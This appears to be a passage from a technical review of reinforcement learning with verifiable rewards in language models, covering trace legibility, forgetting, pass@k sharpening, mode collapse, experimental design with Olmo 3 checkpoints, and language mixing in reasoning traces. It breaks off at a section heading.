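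The base models kept generating new questions after answering, so Sullivan and Koller recorded the first and last answers separately. Qwen often gave the right answer first, then obscured it with more text. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems and had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour and is slight when the base model can already do the task.

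The results fit that hypothesis, but they come from three models that differ in many other ways. The experiment also lacks legibility scores for the untrained models, so it cannot show whether RLVR made the traces less legible or SFT, which trained the models directly on clear worked solutions, made them more legible. The measure favours traces that reach their answer early, however they are worded.

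The published examples are more clumsy than unreadable. One Llama trace opens with "The shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes". Another gives the $100 price of grooming a dog as the price of the dog, which comes closer to changing the meaning. The models did use their traces, since replacing a trace with one from a different question lowered the probability of the original answer. In the Llama and Gemma runs, models trained from different seeds were also worse at interpreting one another's traces after RLVR than after SFT, which suggests that each run had developed its own patterns of writing.

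### How far RLVR moves a model from its starting point

Other experiments suggest that RLVR usually changes a model less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with different settings. They used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores fell much more for SFT models with similar gains on the new task. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and code, but not the quality of prose.

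Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in its own runs, with a correlation of 0.52 and some cases where a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting. The divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but it cannot replace tests of the abilities a developer wants to keep.

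To explain the small changes, Shenfeld and colleagues point to on-policy sampling, which means that the model learns from responses it has just written. In an idealised setting, they prove that training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ contains all models that are always correct, and $\Pi$ contains the models that the network can represent. If $\Pi$ covers every distribution, the solution is simply the starting model with its wrong responses filtered out. In the toy example, the plain sentences would rise from 20% to 80% and the notes from 5% to 20%, which preserves their 4-to-1 ratio. A run that ended there would write traces exactly as legible as the correct ones it wrote before training.

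The gradient step in the toy example already departs from this ideal, since it widens the ratio. The theorem models training as a series of exact projections and assumes that $\Pi$ is convex, but the set of models a neural network can represent generally isn't convex. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why real networks may not reach the filtered model. To reach it, a network would have to adjust its probabilities consistently at every point where a response can branch. A network can more easily become highly accurate by concentrating probability on a few valid responses. This is the paper's qualitative prediction for runs with a small KL coefficient.

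Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from a fixed file of better and worse responses. On the chemistry task, SimPO, like SFT, moved the model further than GRPO did for the same gain. A simpler on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. The SimPO pairs contrasted correct and incorrect answers rather than answers ranked by human preference, so the result concerns the algorithm and not human taste. It suggests that offline methods such as DPO could disturb unrelated abilities more than RLVR does, while RLHF with PPO, which is also on-policy, may behave more like RLVR.

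### Sharpening and new solutions

If RLVR mostly sharpens, its traces should consist largely of reasoning that the starting model already produced some of the time. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If RLVR raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, it has made the model more reliable at finding solutions without adding any it couldn't already find.

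*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on individual questions, with up to thousands of samples for each. ProRL-1.5B-v2 and its starting model, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both solved 2,388 questions. ProRL-1.5B-v2 also solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On a task about counting legs, the earlier ProRL version succeeded 28% of the time with a single attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

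Wu and colleagues also gave both models reasoning traces written by Claude Sonnet 4 for problems that ProRL could no longer solve. For those from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12, meaning that ProRL predicted the text less well. For newly solved Olympiad problems, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. RLVR had made some lines of reasoning more likely and others less likely. In some models, the average uncertainty about the next token rose while the final answers became more uniform, so more uniform answers do not necessarily mean more uniform wording.

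Kim and colleagues tested whether sharpening was the whole explanation. They fine-tuned their model on its own correct responses, which should have matched RLVR's improvement if RLVR only made those responses more frequent. Test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%, compared with 74.8% after RLVR. But fine-tuning the original model on the RLVR model's correct responses raised accuracy to 74.2%. The two sets of correct responses evidently differed in quality, although the RLVR responses were not noticeably longer and did not contain more words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

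More recent results show that RLVR can also make new problems solvable. Chen and colleagues followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but over the full run the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so overall pass@256 fell. Once the model solves a problem in one of eight samples, the estimated pass@256 for that problem is almost 100%, and further training on it can only make the responses more uniform. On two difficult benchmarks, continuing training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

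When Chen and colleagues updated a model only on problems where all eight samples failed, its pass@256 rose above that of the untrained model. Standard GRPO ignores such groups of samples, but their version gave the failures a negative advantage, and new solutions appeared as the model moved probability away from its usual mistakes. "New" here means not found in 256 attempts, which shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt was below about 1.2%.

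In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found no narrowing in OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K. Between the first and last checkpoints they examined, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, measured on 128 problems, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three problems. The model's internal signals of arithmetic errors hardly changed, but its activations at the final answer did. On harder mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues counted 83 gains and 104 losses for an OLMo model of the same size.

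On balance, sharpening accounts for most of what these runs did, though they also produced some new solutions to problems near the limit of the model's ability. If Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis is right, odd language should appear mainly with those new solutions. None of the pass@k experiments measured legibility, so the only evidence for the hypothesis still comes from Sullivan and Koller's three models.

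### Why preference optimisation concentrates probability too

RLHF, DPO and RLVR with a KL penalty share the exact solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

With a binary verifier, two correct responses have the same reward, so the exponential equals one and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Rare correct responses therefore remain rare. *SAGE* (2026) describes how, in practice, probability concentrates on responses the reference model already made likely, and unusual solutions gain little from being correct.

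A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score. Suppose one opening for a frog story scores 0.1 higher than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose it only 52.5% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.05$ the exact solution multiplies its odds over the other opening by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A difference of 0.5, equivalent to a 62% preference, multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Real runs usually stop well short of the exact solution, but they move towards it. In theory, then, a preference reward can narrow the choice among acceptable responses more than a binary verifier does.

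GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards both tend to produce target distributions concentrated on a few outputs, even if the direction of the KL penalty is reversed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards concentration to maximising average reward, whatever the source of the reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and how well depends on $\beta$. The paper's alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so common successes receive less reward than rare ones.

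*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows that the exact solution gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference model could produce, but this is little help in practice. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response that starts out as likely as another but scores one point lower ends up about 485 million times less likely, so it would almost never appear in a sample.

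Preference optimisation usually scores stories and conversation directly, so the reward's small biases toward a tone or an opening directly affect that text. RLVR on mathematics narrows the model's mathematical responses directly, but affects stories only through the shared parameters. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect RLVR to narrow open-ended writing less than preference optimisation does, and no reason to expect it to narrow such writing more.

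## Designing a comparison that isolates the effect

RLVR is usually the last of several training stages, so a finished model's prose also reflects its pretraining data, the demonstrations it imitated and the preferences it learned. To attribute a change in open-ended text to RLVR, a researcher needs to test the checkpoints from immediately before and immediately after that stage under the same conditions. Developers often publish only the final checkpoint, but the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3, its family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, along with the data and code, so outsiders can make the comparison.

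### The three Olmo 3 lineages

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three lineages that grow from one base model. Think models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Instruct models answer directly. The remaining lineage consists of RL-Zero runs. The settings for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions were:

| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
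| Starting point | Base model | Think's SFT checkpoint | Base model |
| SFT | 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces | 2.2 million examples without traces | None |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs | None |
| RL prompts | 104,869 | 171,950 | 13,314 |
| RL steps | 1,400 | 450 | 2,000 |
| Longest response in RL | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

Other RL-Zero runs trained on code, format constraints, general chat or a mixture.

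Instruct's SFT starts from a model already trained on 2.3 million reasoning traces, most of them written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The team chose this start because it raised an intermediate model's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. If Think and Instruct share a habit of wording, the habit may come from those traces rather than from the reinforcement learning that both went through later.

The DPO stage doesn't represent human taste in any simple way either. For Think, the preferred response in each pair came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. Instruct's data added pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and multi-turn conversations. The team also limited the length difference within its chat pairs to 100 tokens, to discourage long-winded answers.

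### Why two released models are not enough

AlpacaEval results show how misleading a comparison of finished models can be. In this benchmark, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to chat requests with those of a reference model, and the score is a length-adjusted win rate. Such judges have biases, but Ettinger and colleagues used the same judge at every stage.

| AlpacaEval score | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
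|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The finished 7B models differ by 11.2 points, but 7.3 points of that gap existed before reinforcement learning (RL) began. Comparing a finished model with its SFT checkpoint doesn't isolate the effect of RL either. Instruct 32B gained 17.6 points overall between the two, even though it lost 9.9 points in the RL stage.

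Each 7B score is the average of three evaluation runs. Across repeated runs of the same model, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of about 1.24, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.0. Instruct 7B's fall of 2.4 points is probably more than evaluation noise, but Think 7B's gain of 1.5 may be noise.

The team also continued the Think 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same data and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The two checkpoints differ mainly in how long the same stage lasted. With the longer run, the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, while the score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar format constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

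Comparing even adjacent checkpoints takes care. For Instruct, the team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates and chose the final model based on its average score, the length of its answers and an informal trial. Anyone comparing the released checkpoints therefore needs to confirm which DPO candidate was the parent. Because the team selected partly on benchmark scores, the reinforcement learning stage also looks slightly better on those benchmarks than it would in a typical run.

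The same problem affects claims about RLVR's drawbacks. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR tends to make models answer questions they would previously have left unanswered. In their test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning left 103. But a model of the same size that was trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning, left 102. In this family, the change therefore appears with SFT on reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning has no visible further effect.

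### Olmo 3's rewards were not all verifiable

Ettinger and colleagues call their final stage RLVR, but they describe its rewards as "a mixture of verifiable and LM-judge rewards". Programs checked the mathematics, code and format constraints. For chat, Qwen3 32B scored each response between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one existed. The judge's instructions also asked it to consider helpfulness, creativity and level of detail, so the score was a subjective rating of quality even when there was a reference answer.

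Chat made up 20% of the prompts for Think (21,387 of 104,869) and 29% for Instruct (49,950 of 171,950). The changes in AlpacaEval scores therefore reflect direct rewards for good chat as well as any side effects of verifiable rewards. This also affects studies that use these checkpoints. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces output diversity through 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints and describes the RL rewards as verifiable, but its results for Think and Instruct also reflect the judge's rewards for chat.

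The judge's reward may even have masked a side effect. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a Think SFT checkpoint only on format constraints, its AlpacaEval score fell as its score on IFEval, a test of such constraints, rose. Training on the full mixture gave a similar IFEval score without the drop on AlpacaEval. The team credits the judge's reward, which is plausible, but the mixture also added mathematics and code and reduced the share of format constraints. A run that removed only the judged prompts from the full mixture would show whether the judge's reward prevented the drop.

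Among the released models, the RL-Zero models trained on mathematics, code and format constraints best isolate the effect of verifiable rewards. But they start from a base model with no post-training in conversation, so they don't show what verifiable rewards do to a model that already converses well. To test that, a researcher could rerun the RL stage from the Instruct DPO checkpoint without the chat prompts.

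### Training a matched preference-optimised model

A before-and-after comparison measures what an RLVR stage did, but preference optimisation might have changed the text in the same way. Testing this requires a second run from the same checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues came close to this design when they applied DPO, reinforcement learning or both to the 7B Think SFT checkpoint:

| | Average of ten benchmarks | IFEval | GPQA |
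|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 77.9 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 82.3 | 50.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average by 1.8 points from the SFT checkpoint and by 1.4 from the DPO checkpoint. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lowered the score by 3.1 points from the SFT checkpoint and raised it by 1.6 from the DPO checkpoint. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, and repeated runs on GPQA had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 from evaluation noise alone. The 3.1-point fall is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning harms scientific knowledge or that DPO protects it.

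None of the ten benchmarks tests chat. The DPO and RL runs also differed in more than the reward, because they used different prompts and because DPO learned from text that Qwen models had written, whereas the RL run learned from its own responses. A study of the reward itself has to change these things one at a time. The following set of runs, all from one checkpoint and with one algorithm such as GRPO, would do so:

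| Run | Training prompts | Reward | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mathematics | Answer match | Compared with the starting checkpoint, the whole effect of RLVR |
| B | Mathematics | Random | Compared with A, the effect of rewarding correct answers |
| C | Mathematics | Preference-trained reward model | Compared with A, the effect of replacing the verifier |
| D | Conversation | The same reward model | Compared with C, the effect of the prompts |

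Run C addresses the objection from Yin and colleagues that comparisons of RLVR and RLHF usually change the prompts along with the reward. The reward model should score only the final answer, because scoring the reasoning trace too could itself cause a difference from run A. A developer choosing between RLVR and DPO may also want a DPO run, but that run would change the algorithm as well as the reward.

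Run B adapts a control from the Olmo 3 project. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model with random rewards to check that it had not memorised the test questions, since such rewards can bring out memorised answers. They found that its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. In a study of prose, the same control would show how far wording drifts when a model trains on its own samples with an uninformative reward.

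The runs also need a common stopping rule. After the same number of steps, one model may have moved much further from the starting model than another, so a difference in their prose could come from how far each moved and not from the kind of reward. Saving checkpoints throughout training lets the researcher compare the runs both at equal steps and at equal KL divergence from the starting model. A difference that appears in both comparisons is more likely to come from the kind of reward.

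### Holding the evaluation fixed

Tu and colleagues identify three faults that can inflate a reported gain: unequal evaluation budgets, a drop in how often the model declines to answer, and test questions that were in the training data. When budgets are unequal, the trained model usually gets more attempts per question. A model that is right 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@5 of 83%, so comparing the starting model's pass@1 with the trained model's pass@5 would show a large gain even if training had changed nothing.

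To measure how much such choices matter, they re-evaluated seven released models under the same conditions, averaging 32 single attempts per question. Eight of the 14 published scores were higher than the new ones and six were lower. The largest gap was for Open-RS3-1.5B on the 2024 AIME competition, where the published score was 46.7% and the new one was 30.9%. AIME has only 30 questions, and Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and decoding settings alone can move a score on it by 3 to 5 points. These figures cover only the trained models' scores, so they show how sensitive the evaluation is but don't measure how much RLVR contributed.

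One check for memorised questions shows a model the first 80% of a problem and asks it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer for 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test set, but for none in AIME 2025. Any method that brings out memorised answers could therefore raise the MATH-500 score. Chat prompts can leak into training data too. When Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for 13-token sequences from their 15 test sets, nine sets had an overlap of 2% or less, but the other six had between 7% and 30%.

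The reporting standard that Tu and colleagues propose has three parts:

- Give both models the same number of attempts and the same decoding settings, plot accuracy against the number of attempts, and report the spread over at least three seeds.
- Report how many questions each model left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions that both attempted, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If an LLM judge supplies the scores, repeat the judging with different instructions or orderings.
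- Screen the test set for contamination and include at least one clean set.

This standard would prevent many false claims, but it covers only measurement. A study could follow every item and still compare two models with different SFT data. The evidence for the standard comes from mathematics, code and factual questions, so a study of prose has to adapt it.

Using the same decoding settings for both checkpoints can favour one of them. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. A shared setting is right for the main comparison, but repeating the test at each model's recommended setting shows whether the conclusion depends on the shared setting.

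Templates, the fixed text placed around a user's request, cause a similar problem. Ettinger and colleagues found that their base model did far better with a plain prompt than with the usual post-training template and its reasoning tags. If a researcher tests the base and trained checkpoints of an RL-Zero run in a template that only the trained one has learned, part of the apparent gain comes from familiarity with the format. Testing both checkpoints in two templates helps separate that familiarity from the other effects of training.

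The token limit must also be the same for both checkpoints, and high enough for the one that writes longer responses. A response cut off at the limit can look incoherent even if the model was writing normally, so the number of cut-off responses should be reported with every result. Both checkpoints should run on the same serving software, since faults in it can also corrupt text. Reasoning traces and final answers need separate analysis. Karouzos and colleagues removed the traces before measuring anything, then tested the Think models again with an empty trace to separate what the weights had learned from the effect of reasoning before answering.

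### How many prompts, responses and training runs

Suppose a judge compares responses from the checkpoints before and after RLVR, one pair per prompt. If the stage made no difference, the later checkpoint would win 50% of the time. Detecting a true win rate of 55%, with a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of success, requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

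independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. A win rate of 60% needs only about 190 comparisons, but one of 52% needs about 4,900. These are comparisons with a winner, so ties have to come on top. Comparing each checkpoint with a third model and subtracting the win rates, as AlpacaEval scores invite readers to do, is less efficient. Telling 55% from 50% that way takes about 1,560 comparisons per checkpoint if the two sets of results are independent.

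Several responses to one prompt do not count as that many independent comparisons. If the later checkpoint is better at frog stories, it will tend to win most comparisons on the frog prompt. With $m$ responses for each of $N$ prompts, and a correlation $\rho$ between results on the same prompt, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 independent comparisons. Fifty prompts with 16 responses each give 800 comparisons, but these are worth only 94 independent ones if the correlation between outcomes on the same prompt is $\rho = 0.5$, and 320 if $\rho = 0.1$. Reaching 780 at $\rho = 0.5$ would take about 415 prompts with 16 responses each, or 780 prompts with one response each. Repeated samples are essential for measuring variety within a prompt, but for an average over many kinds of request, adding prompts is more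 useful than adding responses per prompt. Asking three judges about the same pair of responses doesn't create new comparisons.

Rare faults need larger samples still. If a researcher reads 300 independent outputs and finds none that is incoherent, the true rate could still be close to 1%. The 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a run of 300 clean outputs would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

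Lowering the upper limit on the rate of incoherent text to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs, none of them incoherent. Suppose RLVR raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, a fivefold increase that users of a busy service would notice. A sample of 300 outputs from the checkpoint after RLVR would still have a 22% chance of containing no incoherent text. Detecting the increase reliably would take roughly 2,900 outputs from each checkpoint. The prompts should also resemble real use, because testing only short conversations would miss a fault that appears only in long ones.

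None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. Runs that differ only in random seed sample different responses and can pick up different habits. Suppose the win rate against the starting checkpoint has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. With one RLVR run and one preference-optimised run, the difference between their win rates has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, however many prompts the researcher uses. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the average win rates falls to 1.3 points. The variation that Ettinger and colleagues report comes from repeated evaluations of the same models, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

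Repeating a full-size run takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Think 7B originally took about 15 days, and about 6 after the team improved its software, so running five seeds in succession would occupy the hardware for a month. It takes less compute to estimate the variation between seeds on a smaller model or a shorter run, as Sullivan and Koller did with five seeds per method, and then make one comparison at full size. The full-size comparison can show whether the effect has the same direction in the larger model, but a small difference could still be due to the seed.

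## Checking for mixed languages

Language mixing, such as a Chinese word in an English sentence, is easy to spot without judging the text's quality. It is harder to tell whether the verifiable reward caused it, because a model can also pick up mixing from its pretraining data or from the reasoning traces it imitated.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the consistency reward

The first prominent case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025. Its RL-Zero run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, lasted 10,400 steps, and rewarded only correct answers and the required tags. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's traces as hard to read and occasionally mixing English and Chinese. The run included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the current model. The penalty could therefore slow a change of language, but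 it did not tie the model to its starting point. The developers suspect that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English.

DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it with a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. They added this share directly to the rest of the reward. For example, a 200-word trace with 20 words in another language scores 0.9.

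The developers tested how the language-consistency reward affected performance on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores fell slightly. The developers accepted the loss because people find the traces easier to read. The effect was small and appeared on only one of two benchmarks in one 7B model, but later papers often cite it as proof that mixing languages helps reasoning.

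The finished DeepSeek-R1 still has a milder form of the language-mixing problem. It may reason and reply in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the journal version of the paper, also lists occasional mixing as a limitation.

### Warnings about other models

The Chinese developer Qwen had published a similar warning in 2024. The model card for its experimental reasoning model, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, lists language mixing first among the model's limitations. *Update README.md*, by hzhwcmhf, replaced an earlier wording, according to which the model would only "occasionally" mix languages, making its output somewhat less coherent and clear.

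Research models still mixed languages in 2026. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found frequent Chinese and English words in reasoning traces that the model M-Thinker was supposed to write in other languages. Sullivan and Koller cite user complaints from 2026 about the idiosyncratic English of Anthropic's Claude models, which is a separate problem from language mixing. Neither paper gives a rate of language mixing for a commercial model released in 2026.

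### Which training stage starts the mixing

The most detailed counts come from Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They gave models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families the 500 problems of MATH-500 in Chinese and in English, and counted each point where the text changed language. These are the results for the Chinese prompts:

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Tokens per switch | Text not in Chinese |
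|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR on the base model | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes RLVR | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% |
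| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's data | 23.6% | 1,129 | 0.31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's data | 21.2% | 1,292 | 0.24% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers mixing, while SFT and RLHF suppress it. They attribute the suppression to demonstrations being mostly in one language and to RLHF giving single-language answers higher rewards. The Qwen models fit this account. QwQ-32B-Preview switches languages about nine times as often per token as its parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so its longer responses alone don't explain the extra switching.

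The DeepSeek models fit less well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the only model in the table whose difference from its parent comes from RLVR alone, and it switched on fewer problems than DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with the consistency reward. Li and colleagues suggest this is because they always took the most likely token, whereas sampling would bring out rarer behaviour. The comparison also depends on the measure, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched rarely but then stayed in the other language for longer, so more of its text was not in Chinese. Its parent, DeepSeek-V3-Base, switched on 32.2% of problems, but Li and colleagues disregard that figure because the base model rambled.

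Li and colleagues also group the two distilled models with the RLVR models, although DeepSeek trained the distilled ones only with SFT. Both distilled models mix languages on more than a fifth of the Chinese problems. A model can therefore learn to mix languages by imitating another model's outputs, without being trained on verifiable rewards itself. Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary because they had no controlled comparison between training stages.

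### Mixing over the course of one run

Checkpoints from a single run give better evidence. Li and colleagues examined Tina-Open-RS1, which starts from the 1.5B distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and trains a small set of added parameters with GRPO. They sampled responses to English MATH-500 problems and compared the average rewards of mixed-language and single-language responses.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average reward, mixed | Average reward, single language |
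|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

The share of responses that mixed languages rose from a quarter to all of them. Mixed responses earned higher average rewards up to step 800 and slightly lower ones at step 1,200, although Li and colleagues write that mixed responses did better "consistently". The percentages and averages are consistent with a sample of 64 responses per checkpoint. If that was the sample size, the comparison at step 1,200 is between 55 mixed responses and only nine others.

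The rates in this run are hard to reconcile with the other results. On English prompts, the larger distilled models never switched language, and even QwQ-32B-Preview switched on only 0.6% of problems. A different model size or random sampling might explain part of the gap, but 100% shouldn't be treated as typical until someone repeats the measurement.

### How GRPO reinforces a language nobody rewarded

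The eight responses about the baker's rolls show how mixing can spread. The two correct responses have an advantage of +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58. Suppose both correct responses and one wrong one mix English and Chinese. The mean advantage of the mixed responses is

$$\frac{1.73 + 1.73 - 0.58}{3} = +0.96$$

while the five English-only responses average −0.58. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct mixed responses, including the Chinese ones, although the verifier read only the number 25. As with any other wording that accompanies correct answers, the mixing need not have helped with the arithmetic. Once every response in a group mixes languages, the verifier's reward offers no contrast that would favour going back.

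An experiment that artificially linked language to success confirms that this can happen. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. The examples taught it to answer A questions correctly when it reasoned in English and refuse them when it reasoned in Chinese, and to do the reverse for B questions. They then ran GRPO on B questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of language.

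| | B questions before | B questions after | A questions before | A questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned in Chinese | 42% | 97% | 40% | 95% |
| Answered correctly | 38% | 87% | 55% | 11% |

Training with the reward made the model switch to Chinese even on A questions, which were not in the training run, and its accuracy on them collapsed. A KL penalty of 0.04 did not prevent this. The model wrote whole traces in Chinese rather than mixing languages within a trace, and the link between language and success came from the fine-tuning. But questions with the two labels were otherwise of the same kind, so Chinese had no natural advantage for solving them. A language can therefore become dominant during RLVR without being better for reasoning.

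A consistency reward has the most effect in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the consistency term adds 0.9 for a mixed trace and 1.0 for an English one. In the group above, the mixed responses still have an average advantage of +0.89 and the others −0.53, because the rewards for accuracy differ far more than those for language. If all eight answers are correct and three of them mix languages, the rewards differ only by language. GRPO divides this small difference by an equally small standard deviation, so each mixed response gets an advantage of −1.29 and each English one +0.77.

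### Forcing the model into one language

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking every token from the unwanted language while QwQ-32B-Preview was writing. On the Chinese version of MATH-500, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.0017).

The same restriction improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data, where such problems appear mostly in Chinese. The model reasons about them better in Chinese but still tends to switch to English.

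The 5.6 points may overstate the value of mixing languages, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because blocking tokens itself disrupts the model's writing. If a model is about to write "undefined" and cannot, it has to continue with a word it considered much less likely. DeepSeek's ablation avoided this disruption by training the model towards one language, and its mathematics scores hardly changed.

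Li and colleagues also tested individual language switches, some natural and some forced, on the Gaokao problems by generating the rest of the response with and without each switch. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was correct at 76% of the 2,670 labelled positions, helped at 14% and hurt at 10%. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which switches would help, and used it to block or force switches during generation. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. Each Gaokao test split contained about 24 problems, so the 2.9-point gain is less than one problem per split.

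### Why the result may be particular to Chinese and English

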